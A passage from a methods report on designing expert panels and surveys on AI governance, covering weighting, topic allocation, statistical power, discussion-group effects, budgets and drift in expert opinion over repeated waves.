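| Ties, works at a lab | 4 | 1.03 | 4.1% |
| Ties, works elsewhere | 26 | 0.42 | 10.9% |
| No ties, works at a lab | 6 | 2.65 | 15.9% |
| No ties, works elsewhere | 64 | 1.08 | 69.1% |

Raking needs only the two overall targets. The designer doesn't have to know how many people in the target population both have ties and work at a lab, which would be hard to count. But raking can give a few people a lot of influence. In this example, six experts determine 16% of the result, which makes it less precise than the average of 100 equal votes.

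LEAP used raking to weight the responses by experience, age, ties to effective altruism, gender, continent, education and lab affiliation, and gave each profession a quarter of the weight. Weighting the professions equally is a judgement about what the panel should represent. Policy specialists made up 16% of invitees and 34% of respondents, and neither share is right for AI governance. Publishing the results for each profession alongside the total is safer.

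After weighting, the share of experts with ties to effective altruism fell to 12% and the share from leading labs rose to 16%, both close to their targets. The typical change in LEAP's aggregate forecasts was zero, and the largest was 0.38 of a standard deviation of the experts' forecasts.

This is reassuring about the characteristics LEAP measured, but weights cannot correct for a difference that nobody recorded. Suppose a sampling frame includes 200 lab employees, half of whom favour the licensing law. If 10% of its supporters and 5% of its opponents accept the invitation, the panel gets ten supporters and five opponents, and support among lab staff appears to be 67% instead of 50%. Raking might then triple the weight of all 15 because labs are underrepresented, which would leave support among them at 67% and triple the error's effect on the overall result.

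LEAP's stability may also not carry over to governance, because professional groups may disagree more about what companies should do than about AI's capabilities and adoption. A programme on governance measures should therefore repeat the comparison with its own data.

The coordinator can look for unrecorded differences by sending a one-minute question, ideally one that the panel also answers, to everyone who declines the invitation. If 40% of the decliners who reply support licensing and 60% of the panel does, the panel is probably too favourable to it. Some people will ignore this question too, so the comparison shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. The invitation also needs careful wording, because a letter about "the urgent risks of AI" will attract different people from one about "AI policy".

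### Three ways to hand out the topics

Scores are easiest to compare across topics when every expert answers every topic, because the same people produce all of them. But two private rounds and two short discussions take an hour and three-quarters per topic, so 24 topics would take each expert 42 hours. Few would finish, and most would have to guess about subjects they don't know. The approach does work for very short questions. For example, all the MIT and Queensland panellists named their top three concerns.

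For their longer questions, Saeri and colleagues let experts choose the risks they knew about. Experts therefore didn't have to guess about unfamiliar risks, but some risks had far more raters than others. The lack of transparency in AI systems had 163 raters, while environmental harm had 34. Environmental harm was also one of only five risks that the panel gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations in place. That estimate may be right, but it comes from the 12.5% of panellists who said they knew the subject.

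People often study a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and especially concerned about their own fields. This effect is probably stronger for some risks than for others, so it could change the ranking as well as raise the scores. Someone might work on transparency because it is an interesting technical problem, but probably few people specialise in AI-enabled weapons without finding them alarming.

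A third approach is to assign topics at random within each expert's competence. Experts tick every topic on which they could give an informed answer, and the coordinator randomly assigns them some of those topics. An expert who ticks nine topics might get four, but she cannot choose the four she feels most strongly about.

The MIT and Queensland figures suggest that this would have been feasible. Their panellists claimed knowledge of 8.4 risks on average. If each of the 272 experts had rated four risks, they would have supplied 1,088 sets of ratings, or about 45 per risk. Every risk except environmental harm had more than 45 experts available. Each expert would have had about half as much work on average, and the raters would have been spread more evenly than in the actual study, where one risk had nearly five times as many as another. The coordinator would have to assign experts to the topics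 with the fewest available experts first, and could balance the professions on each topic at the same time.

Random allocation stops experts from choosing among the topics they ticked, but they still decide which ones to tick. Asking them to tick topics they have worked on, rather than topics they care about, should help. The coordinator can also compare experts who ticked few topics with those who ticked many, because the first group had more control over which topics they were assigned.

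### Keeping the topics connected

When each expert answers only some of the topics, statisticians call the arrangement an incomplete block design, where a block is the set of topics that one expert receives. Two such designs can collect the same total number of answers but differ greatly in what they allow readers to compare.

Suppose 240 experts each take four of 24 topics. That makes 960 sets of answers, or 40 per topic. The 24 topics form 276 pairs, and each expert covers six of them, so the panel covers 1,440 pairs, counting repeats. If the coordinator varies the combinations, about five experts will have rated both topics in any given pair.

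The coordinator could instead divide the topics into six fixed blocks of four and give each block to 40 experts. Every topic again gets 40 experts, but no expert answers topics from more than one block.

| | Varied combinations | Six fixed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per topic | 40 | 40 |
| Pairs of topics that share any experts | All 276 | 36 |
| Experts shared by each of those pairs | About 5 | 40 |
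| Pairs with no expert in common | 0 | 240 |

Some experts score more generously than others, so topics are easier to compare when they share experts. If the combination of topics varies from expert to expert, each topic is linked to many others through shared experts, and a statistical model can estimate each expert's generosity and each topic's score together.

Fixed blocks distort comparisons between topics less if the coordinator assigns experts to them at random, because the six groups then differ only by chance. If the coordinator instead assigns experts by speciality, with lawyers taking the legal topics and engineers the technical ones, nobody can tell whether lower scores on the legal topics reflect weaker measures or harsher raters.

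Group discussions complicate the varied design because everyone who discusses a topic must be assigned it. One solution is to vary the combinations of topics between groups instead of between individuals. The 240 experts could form 48 groups of five, each with its own set of four topics, and each topic would go to eight groups. Each set of four contains six pairs of topics, which makes 288 across all the groups. Only 276 different pairs exist, so a careful assignment can give every pair to at least one group.

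Some experts can't answer questions on some topics, so no plan for dividing the topics will work perfectly. A few topics that nearly everyone understands, such as incident reporting, can link the groups. The coordinator can give one of these to every group and vary the rest.

### How the WHO divided its experts

Hald and colleagues needed estimates for 19 hazards, from *Salmonella* to lead, in each of 14 groups of countries. That makes 266 combinations, more than most AI governance programmes would have to cover. They created a panel of six to 15 people for each hazard, and several experts sat on more than one panel.

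Ten panels were global, and their members gave estimates for all 14 groups of countries. The other nine were regional, and their members answered only for places where they had experience. The two types have opposite weaknesses. The global panel on *Brucella*, a bacterium that people often catch from farm animals or raw milk, attributed 75% of cases to food in the lowest-mortality countries of the Americas and 44% in the rest of the continent. Largely the same people gave both figures, so the gap should reflect the places, but some of them were judging countries they hardly knew. For *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, the regional panels put food's share at about 35% in South-East Asia and 15% in Africa. These experts knew their regions better, but some of the gap could come from the choice of experts.

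Some experts served on several panels and gave answers in each, and the panels shared some seed questions (questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon find out). This let the team check whether one panel performed very differently from another. An AI governance programme could copy this structure, with measures in place of hazards and countries in place of regions.

The organisers started from WHO networks and asked each contact for more names until they had enough to fill the panels. They approached 299 people, of whom 154 expressed interest and 103 sent in their papers. After three exclusions, 100 enrolled. Of these, 78 completed a telephone interview and 73 returned their answers, 72 of whom were included in the final data. The panel on lead shrank from ten people to six. A programme that loses the same share after enrolment would need to enrol about 330 experts to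 finish with 240.

The WHO has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026) report that about 150 experts supplied more than 1,400 sets of assessments, each for one hazard in one region. That is about nine sets per expert, so a modest panel can cover a very large number of hazard and region combinations if its members are willing to answer repeatedly.

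### Pay and fatigue

The WHO paid its experts nothing, and lack of time was the main reason people dropped out. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for 12 surveys, or about $167 each, and awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. At the median of 44 minutes per survey, the base pay comes to about $227 an hour. The true rate is probably lower, because the survey's timer stops when people leave the page to look something up.

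Paying 240 experts at LEAP's rate for seven hours each, spread across four topics, would cost about $380,000. A programme could pay less, but a low fee may give senior engineers no incentive to take part, even if it still attracts doctoral students. Some civil servants cannot accept payment at all, but offering to donate their fees to charity would help recruit them.

Experts can also be rewarded with authorship. The MIT and Queensland study has more than 180 co-authors outside its core team, many of them panellists. Offering authorship costs little and probably appeals most to academics, who benefit more from publications. It may appeal less to people at AI companies, who might need their employer's permission. Only nine of the study's panellists worked at a frontier AI company, though the reward may not be the reason.

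The number of questions per topic can tire experts as much as the number of topics. For each risk, Saeri and colleagues asked for up to 38 numbers: probabilities for five levels of severity in two scenarios, ratings of vulnerability and responsibility for seven kinds of organisation or person, and ratings of vulnerability for 14 industries. An expert who answered every question on the average of 8.4 risks would have entered about 320 numbers in the first round.

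Tired experts may give shorter reasons and choose the middle of the scale more often. If every expert answers questions about audits first and compute thresholds last, some of the difference between their answers on the two topics will come from fatigue. Randomizing the topic order for each expert or group spreads the effect evenly across topics. It also lets the coordinator measure the effect by comparing answers on the same topic from people who saw it first and last.

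### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about AI companies work for them or depend on them for money. The WHO asked every candidate to declare their interests and rejected two over possible conflicts. It also barred the leaders of its hazard task forces, and everyone on the task force that ran the study, from serving as experts. An AI governance programme that applied the same standard strictly would lose most of its experts from AI labs, along with consultants who sell audits and campaigners who have lobbied for particular laws.

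Asking experts to declare conflicts of interest for each topic would exclude fewer people. Someone whose firm sells audits could skip the audit topic and still judge compute thresholds. If topics are allocated at random, the coordinator only has to remove the audit topic from that person's list before the draw. Where too few experts would remain, those with conflicts can take part, and the report can give the result with and without them. Confidential information can also keep experts from taking part. Some LEAP panellists decline to answer questions on which they hold such information, so the best-informed people may not be among those who answer.

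Funders have interests too. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT and Queensland study and reviewed its design, and two of the contributing authors work there. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation. They add that some panellists may hold posts at organisations with a stake in AI. Because the answers are anonymous, readers cannot see whether those panellists answered differently. Publishing separate averages for panellists with and without a declared interest would show any difference without naming anyone.

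### A small pool of specialists

Few people understand both AI and the field that a given question is about. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop they held, where 22 experts discussed how to estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know the subject deeply and understand enough about AI development, and that such people are even rarer than ordinary specialists. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more professionals learn how AI systems work in practice.

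The people who design the studies also overlap. Four of that paper's 11 authors also co-authored the MIT and Queensland study, including Malcolm Murray, who led the malware workshop. Elie Alhajjar, a co-author of RAND's Delphi, co-authored the MIT and Queensland study too. Two panels that look independent may therefore share members, or contain people who have already discussed the same questions. A programme that runs two panels on one topic to see how much the results vary should first check the members' names for overlap, even if it never publishes them.

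A designer can widen the pool by recruiting from neighbouring fields. A person who has certified aircraft or inspected banks knows how audits fail, and a good briefing could supply the necessary facts about AI. The designer could also recruit skilled forecasters. Participants in the workshop thought forecasters might match specialists on some estimates, but doubted they would on highly technical questions. The coordinator can test both ideas by giving the newcomers a few of the same topics as the specialists and comparing the two groups' answers and reasons.

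The size of the pool also limits how often a programme can consult experts. LEAP's extended list had 881 policy specialists, of whom 96 took part. A programme that needs 40 people with legal or policy expertise on each of 12 topics has 480 places to fill. If only those 96 were willing, each would have to take five topics.

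## How many topics and how many experts

When specialists are scarce, a designer needs to know how many answers each topic requires. The number depends on whether the goal is a result for each topic, a ranking of topics or an average across topics.

### Precision on one topic

For a yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ number of experts)

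In the MIT and Queensland Delphi, the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. If those experts were a random sample, the margin of error for a share near 50% would be about 17 percentage points with 34 experts and about 8 with 163. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many experts.

*Mapping acceptance* (2024), which describes surveys in which people briefly rate many topics, recommends at least 100 participants per topic. This recommendation is based on experience rather than a calculation. A sample of 100 gives a margin of about 10 points. The ministry with five measures in its draft bill would need 500 sessions to reach that number. Its 400 sessions provide 80 experts per topic and a margin of 11 points, so another 100 sessions would reduce the margin by only about one point.

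The margin of error is smaller if the panel includes much of the population. Suppose a country has only 100 people who have tested frontier models for a regulator, and 50 of them answer. The usual formula gives a margin of 14 points, but because half the population answered, the margin falls to about 10. This correction applies only if the ministry wants to know what those 100 people think. If it treats their answers as evidence about how well audits work, the 100 are themselves a sample of the people who could have held such jobs.

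### When a ranking means something

The table gives the five risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel rated most severe.

| Risk | Experts who claimed the field | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
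| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

To see how far the panel was from settling the order of the top four, we need the idea of power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With a separate panel for each topic, 80% power requires

experts per topic = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

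The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. If experts' severity scores have a standard deviation of one point, detecting the gap of 0.02 between third and fourth place would take about 39,000 experts per risk. Detecting a gap of half a point would take 63 experts per risk.

The intervals for catastrophic harm all overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that two risks are equal. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 8.7 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 6.6 points if we treat the two groups of raters as independent. This is the widest gap among the ten possible pairs of the five risks, however. Allowing for ten comparisons raises the margin to about 9.5 points, so the difference is no longer clear. Across all 24 risks there are 276 pairs, so about 14 would pass the ordinary 5% test even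 if every risk were equally dangerous.

Counting the risks above a threshold has the same weakness. False information is one of the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but its interval extends below that threshold, to 8.9%.

A programme can publish a range of ranks for each topic instead of a single rank. Suppose that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, a licensing law scores reliably below two of the other 19 measures on a list and reliably above 11. Its rank is then between third and ninth. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) developed methods for such ranges in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*. When they ranked the 50 most populous US commuting zones by how far children rise above their parents' income, the ranges were narrow, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every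 commuting zone. The charity with 30 measures faces a similar choice, because each measure it adds leaves fewer experts for the others and creates more pairs to tell apart.

### Having the same experts rate both topics

Two topics are easier to compare when the same experts rate both, because each expert's general generosity or harshness cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. With n experts on each topic, a standard deviation of S and a correlation of r between an expert's two answers:

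variance of the difference = (2S²/n) × (1 − r)

If 40 experts rate each topic and ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between two topics' average ratings is 0.44 points for separate panels. It falls to 0.31 if the same experts rate both topics and their answers correlate at 0.5, and to 0.20 at a correlation of 0.8. The correlation can also be negative, since experts who see licensing and voluntary standards as rivals may score one high and the other low. In that case, using the same experts makes the comparison less precise than using separate panels.

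Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts to rate two scenarios, and the results show how much a paired comparison can detect. Mean severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual. For all 24 risks, including environmental harm with its 34 raters, the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain, even after a correction for making 24 tests. The question itself probably explains part of this consistency, since few people would answer that sensible efforts make a risk worse.

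If 240 experts each rate four of 24 topics in varied combinations, any two topics share only about five experts. A model that estimates how generously each expert rates can still recover much of the precision gained by having the same panel rate both topics. If generosity explains the whole correlation of 0.5 between an expert's ratings on different topics, the margin of error on the difference between two topics is about 0.35 points, compared with 0.31 for identical panels and 0.44 for separate ones.

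### Averaging an effect over topics

The university group wants to estimate the average effect of a briefing over topics in general, so it has drawn its topics at random. Its estimate for any one topic can differ from that average because the briefing works better or worse on that topic than on most, or because the experts who received it were already more favourable than those who didn't.

Let T be the standard deviation of the true effect between topics and S the standard deviation of answers between experts. On each topic, n experts get the briefing and n others do not. The mean of each group has a variance of S²/n, so the difference between the two means has a variance of 2S²/n. Adding the variation between topics gives T² + 2S²/n for one topic. Averaging over J topics, with different experts on each, divides this by J:

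variance of the average effect = T²/J + 2S²/(nJ)

More experts shrink only the part that contains S. More topics shrink both parts.

The next table shows 800 answers divided among different numbers of topics, with T = 0.2 and S = 1 on a five-point scale. The detectable effect is the smallest effect the study has 80% power to find, and it equals 2.8 times the square root of the variance.

| Topics | Experts per topic | T²/J | 2S²/(nJ) | Detectable effect | After correction for few topics | Limit with unlimited experts, uncorrected |
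|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

With four topics, no number of experts brings the detectable effect below 0.28. The group's original plan of 400 answers, spread over 40 topics, would detect an effect of about 0.29, which is smaller than 800 answers on four topics could detect.

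The four-topic design is even worse than 0.34 suggests, because the analyst has to use the topics in the study to estimate how much the effect varies, and four are too few to estimate it well. The usual test therefore replaces the 1.96 with 3.18 for four topics, but with only 2.09 for 20. After this correction, the four-topic design can detect only effects of about half a point or more.

These estimates depend on T, which nobody has measured for AI governance experts. In the party-cue experiment on the US public, the spread between policies was about a tenth of the spread between people, so using 0.2 here assumes about twice as much relative variation. If T were 0.1, the uncorrected detectable effect would be 0.24 with four topics and 0.21 with 20, so the number of topics would matter little. If T were 0.4, the detectable effect would be 0.59 with four topics and 0.32 with 20.

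A designer could lower T by choosing similar topics, such as technical standards only. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that this raises power but limits the result to topics of that kind.

### The cost of adding a topic

Spreading the answers as thinly as possible looks best in the table, but each topic also needs a question, a briefing and a pilot. Raudenbush and Liu (2000) treat the same trade-off in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, which concerns trials of a treatment at several sites. Sites correspond to topics and patients or pupils to experts. If preparing a topic costs as much as C answers, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

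answers per topic = (2S/T) × √C

With S = 1 and T = 0.2, this is 10 × √C. If preparing a topic costs as much as 16 answers, the best number is 40 per topic. If it costs as much as 100 answers, perhaps because a lawyer has to check every question, the best number is 100. The formula is for an average effect, so a programme that also wants a usable result for each topic should set a minimum number of experts first.

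Researchers who test search engines run each one on a set of topics, and their estimates of how many topics they need have tended to rise. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) traces this history. Early researchers suggested at least 25 topics and then found 50 reliable. Later researchers who calculated statistical power argued for nearly 150, and then for possibly hundreds. Governance experts cost far more than test searches, so those numbers aren't a target here, but the early advice on search engines was too low for the same reason that four topics are too few for this elicitation.

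Measuring how much an effect varies takes more data than measuring its average. With 20 topics and 40 experts on each, chance gives the topic estimates a variance of 0.1, while true variation contributes 0.04. A typical 95% interval for T would run from zero to about 0.45. The group could report the average with some confidence but could not tell whether the briefing works about equally well on every topic.

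### Experts who answer on several topics

The 800 answers above came from 800 different people, more than any AI governance programme could recruit. When each expert answers on several topics, the variance gains extra terms. N is the number of experts and k is the number of topics each one answers. G is the spread in how much experts favour regulation in general, B is the spread in how strongly the briefing affects them, and R is the remaining spread.

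If each expert always gets briefings or never does:

variance = T²/J + 4G²/N + B²/N + 4R²/(Nk)

If each expert gets a briefing on half of her topics:

variance = T²/J + B²/N + 4R²/(Nk)

The term with G disappears because each expert is compared with herself. Judd and colleagues give these terms for experts who answer on every topic, but the same reasoning applies to experts who answer on only a few, as long as the coordinator balances the briefings within each topic. The table below uses 20 topics and 800 answers throughout, and assumes that general favourability accounts for 30% of the variance in answers and that B is 0.2.

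| Experts | Topics each | Briefings | Detectable effect, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | On that topic or not at all | 0.23 |
| 200 | 4 | On all four or none | 0.30 |
| 200 | 4 | On two of the four | 0.21 |
| 40 | 20 | On all 20 or none | 0.53 |
| 40 | 20 | On ten of the 20 | 0.22 |

If the group varied the briefing from topic to topic for each expert, it could get slightly better precision from 200 people than from 800 who each stayed in one treatment group. Even 40 people would be enough to estimate the average effect, if each could manage 20 topics. But switching works only for a treatment that wears off or stays within its topic. A briefing on audits probably has little influence on answers about export controls, but an hour of training in how to estimate probabilities can't be undone. To test training, the programme has to keep each expert in one treatment group, so it needs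 more people.

Judd and colleagues also compare giving every participant the same items with giving each participant different items. For the same number of answers per person, different items always yield more statistical power because the study covers more of them. When items are scarce, they suggest a middle course in which each group of participants gets its own set of items. For example, if 30 people can each give 15 responses, splitting them into three groups with 15 different items each lets the study cover 45 items instead of 15.

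### Comparing kinds of topic

A programme may also want to know whether experts rate binding measures lower than voluntary ones. Unlike a briefing, which can be given with any topic, a measure's status as binding or voluntary is fixed, so the comparison is between two different sets of measures. The number of measures therefore directly limits statistical power.

Suppose differences between measures account for 30% of the variance in answers, and experts rate voluntary measures half a standard deviation higher than mandatory ones on average. By Judd and colleagues' formula, a study with four measures of each kind has at most about 20% power to detect that difference, however many experts answer. With 16 of each kind, the limit is about 70%. RAND's panel preferred some voluntary measures to some mandatory ones, but its 11 categories are too few to support a finding about voluntary measures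 in general.

Researchers often get this balance wrong. Judd and colleagues cite a review of experiments on detecting lies in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. If participants and the items they judge vary about equally, Judd and colleagues advise adding to whichever sample is smaller. Adding 10 topics to an initial 10 usually helps much more than adding 10 experts to an initial 300.

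Anyone checking a programme's average effect should draw new topics as well as new experts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for psychology, where stimuli take the place of topics, and adds that the new study often needs more stimuli than the original to have enough statistical power.

### What discussion groups cost in precision

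After a discussion, members of a group tend to give similar answers, so each additional member contributes less information. If groups have m members and the correlation between members' answers is c, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

For groups of eight and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so a panel of 400 gives about as much precision as 167 people who never met. For groups of five, the factor is 1.8, and the same panel is equivalent to about 222 people.

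The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. In the malware workshop, the final estimates on one question fell into two clusters that did not overlap, which suggests a correlation far above 0.2 on that question. At a correlation of 0.5, 400 people in groups of eight would count as 89 independent people.

Discussion may partly make up for this by correcting misreadings, which reduces the spread of answers. If it lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, the variance falls to 0.64, and multiplying by 2.4 gives 1.54, still about 50% higher than without discussion. Smaller groups help more. Private first estimates avoid the penalty entirely, which is another reason to keep and publish them.

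Written feedback can also make answers depend on each other, and this is harder to measure. In the MIT and Queensland Delphi, all raters of a risk saw the same summary between rounds. If one persuasive comment moved many of them, another panel with other comments might have given different final answers, and the intervals calculated from the final answers would not reflect that. A coordinator could divide 40 experts into four sets of ten and show each set only its own members' comments. This takes no extra time from the experts, and the differences between the four sets would show how much the feedback affects the answers.

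### A budget for 20 topics

An example programme has 20 topics, with ten questions and 40 experts per topic, which makes 800 sessions. If each expert takes four topics, it needs 200 people. The times per session are those assumed earlier to compare the procedures. The margins for answers after discussion assume groups of five and a correlation of 0.2.

| Procedure | Time per session | Total expert hours | Hours per expert | Margin for a share near 50% on one topic |
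|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey round | 50 minutes | 667 | 3.3 | 15 points |
| Two private rounds, discussion of two questions | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1,400 | 7 | 15 points at first, 21 on the two questions after discussion |
| IDEA, 15 minutes per question | 2.5 hours | 2,000 | 10 | 15 points at first, 21 after discussion |
| IDEA, 30 minutes per question | 5 hours | 4,000 | 20 | 15 points at first, 21 after discussion |

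At LEAP's rate of about $227 an hour, the experts' time would cost roughly $150,000 for one survey round and $450,000 for the faster version of IDEA. To bring IDEA's final answers to the survey's 15-point margin, the programme would need 1.8 times as many experts, which would take 3,600 hours. The 2,000 hours needed for the faster IDEA exercise would be enough for a survey with 120 experts per topic and a margin of 9 points, or one covering 60 topics with 40 experts on each.

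These margins measure only how much the results would change with other experts. They don't measure the experts' accuracy, which discussion is meant to improve. A gain as modest as the one in the replication test probably justifies tripling the hours only for the two or three topics on which a government is about to act and a misread question would have serious consequences.

The budget must also allow for dropout. If 21% of experts leave before the last round, as in the MIT and Queensland study, 40 experts per topic become about 32, and the margin for private answers rises from 15 points to 17. To finish with 200 people, the programme would need to start with about 253.

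### What to pilot, simulate and preregister

A pilot quickly shows how long a session takes, but it is much less informative about the correlations. With 40 experts, an observed correlation of 0.5 between answers on two topics is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the same 40 people form eight discussion groups, an estimated correlation of 0.2 within groups is compatible with anything from zero to above 0.5. The designer should therefore plan for a range of correlations and check that the study would still be useful at the unfavourable end of that range.

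Existing tools can do the first calculations. Judd and colleagues provide an online calculator for studies that sample both people and items. It describes variation between topics differently, so users enter a T of 0.2 as a variance of 0.01 (T²/4). *PowerUp!* (Dong and Maynard, 2013) calculates the smallest detectable effect for a range of experimental designs.

No calculator will cover discussion groups, unequal panels and dropout all at once, so the final design needs a simulation. *Power Analyses*, a set of workshop notes, begins by building the experimental design in software. For the briefing study, the designer would then:

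1. Invent 20 true effects with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.2.
2. Invent 200 experts who differ in general favourability, and assign them to topics, briefings and groups exactly as the real plan would.
3. Generate their answers, round them to the five-point scale and delete a fifth of them.
4. Analyse the result with the planned model and record whether it detects the effect.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times.

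Power is the share of runs that detect the effect, and this estimate is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. Running the simulation again with an average effect of zero checks the analysis, which should then detect an effect in about 5% of runs. A much higher figure usually means the model leaves out something in the design. Judd and colleagues have seen published studies in which everyone responded to the same items but the researchers modeled each person's items as unique, which is a version of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

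Deleting answers at random also understates how much dropout can harm the results. If sceptics of regulation are more likely to drop out, the simulation should remove more of their answers, and if the briefing annoys them, it should remove even more from the briefed groups.

The designer can then preregister the study, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting any answers. The plan should state the estimand, the topic list and how the draw will work, the numbers of topics and experts, the model, the rule for incomplete answers, and the smallest effect or difference that would matter to a decision. A programme that runs its topics in batches also needs a rule for when to stop. A designer who tests for an effect after every five topics, and stops as soon as the result passes the 5% test, has about a 13% chance of a false positive over 20 topics.

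## Repeating the questions over time

A programme of 20 topics may well take a year to run, and experts' views on AI can change a lot in that time. Suppose a coordinator asks about audits in January and compute thresholds in December, while support for every measure rises by one point a month on a 100-point scale. If both measures would have scored 60 in January, audits will score 60 and compute thresholds 71. Readers would think the 11-point gap reflected a difference between the measures, when it comes entirely from the dates.

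AI moves fast enough to make this a practical problem. LEAP's fourth survey, or wave, closed on 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model's score of 33% became public. The set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, but experts answering in January would probably have given higher forecasts.

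The ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, included a question on when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't meet the question's definition because the models had already been released, but anyone answering that week would have had it in mind.

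The direction of the drift may be predictable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. If people raise their expectations as they notice such errors, the panel will take AI more seriously by the time it answers questions on later topics.

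### Keeping dates and topics apart

The easiest precaution is to put the topics in random order. This prevents, say, all the international agreements from coming last because they take longest to write up. In the example above, though, two randomly placed topics would still differ by about four points on average because of their dates. Random order makes the error equally likely to favour any topic, but it doesn't shrink the error for a particular pair.

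Asking about every topic in every wave removes most of the effect that changes in the general mood have on comparisons between topics. Suppose 240 experts each answer on four of 24 topics, one per quarter. The coordinator could cover six topics each quarter with 40 experts on each, or all 24 topics each quarter with ten experts on each. Both plans end with 40 experts per topic. Under the second plan, a change in mood raises or lowers the results for all the topics together, so it cancels out when readers compare them. However, all 24 questions have to be ready before the first quarter, and nobody gets a full result on any topic until the year ends, which is too late for a ministry with a bill due in the spring.

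If topics have to run one after another, the coordinator can measure the drift with linking items, such as four short questions that all 240 experts answer in every wave. The coordinator would then subtract any general rise in those answers from the later topics' scores, as for a panel that scores generously. This correction fails after an event that affects only one subject. For example, a chip-smuggling scandal might raise support for export controls by 15 points without changing support for audits. In that case it is better to print the date next to each result and leave the scores uncorrected.

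Keeping each wave short limits how much can change while experts are answering. LEAP's second and fourth waves stayed open for about a month, and its eighth, ninth and tenth for about three weeks. Even three weeks can be too long. In wave 8, which opened on 20 April 2026, experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The record at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with three days left in the wave, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Experts who answered after that could have been forecasting from a record about twice as high as the one earlier respondents had seen.

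A coordinator who records when each answer was given can compare answers from before and after such an event. The comparison is rough because people who answer just before the deadline may differ from the rest in other ways. A shorter window would lose some of the busiest experts, so a week is probably too short for a 44-minute survey.

Readers also need to know when forecasts were made. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts on American democracy, compares forecasts from experts, an online forecasting community and AI systems. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes a warning that the dates of these forecasts differ, gives the day on which the group copied the community's probabilities, and shows which questions changed after the forecasts.

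### The same people, new people or some of each

To repeat a question, the coordinator can go back to the same experts (a standing panel), recruit new ones every time (a fresh sample), or replace a fixed share in each wave (a rotating panel). The choice has a large effect on how small a change the programme can detect. If n experts answer in each wave, their answers have a standard deviation of S, a share P of them answer both times, and the correlation between a person's two answers is r, then

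variance of the change = (2S²/n) × (1 − P × r)

The table assumes 240 experts per wave, a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.7 and LEAP's acceptance rate of 7%. In the rotating panel, each expert serves for four waves, so 60 leave and 60 join each wave.

| | Standing panel | Fresh sample | Rotating panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations per wave after the first | Only to replace dropouts | About 3,400 | About 860, plus replacements |
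| Margin of error on the change from one wave to the next | 2.0 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Dropout | Builds up for as long as the panel runs | None between waves, but each sample may be biased in a new way | Has at most four waves to build up |
| Effect of repeated questioning | Builds up, and nobody can measure it from inside the panel | None | Shows up as a gap between newcomers and veterans |

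Fresh samples would need 800 experts per wave to match the standing panel's margin, and AI governance doesn't have enough experts for that. Even at 240 per wave, the second fresh sample would use up a list as long as LEAP's.

A fresh sample is better for other purposes. When a programme averages two waves to get one estimate, asking the same 240 people twice gives an estimate about as precise as one from 282 independent experts, while two fresh samples of 240 give the precision of 480. New people also haven't learned from earlier surveys. LEAP asks five or six forecasting questions a wave, so a member who answers every month for two years will have worked through more than 100 questions, each with background data. Murphy and colleagues also plan to show members how their forecasts compare with other people's and, once results are in, how accurate they were.

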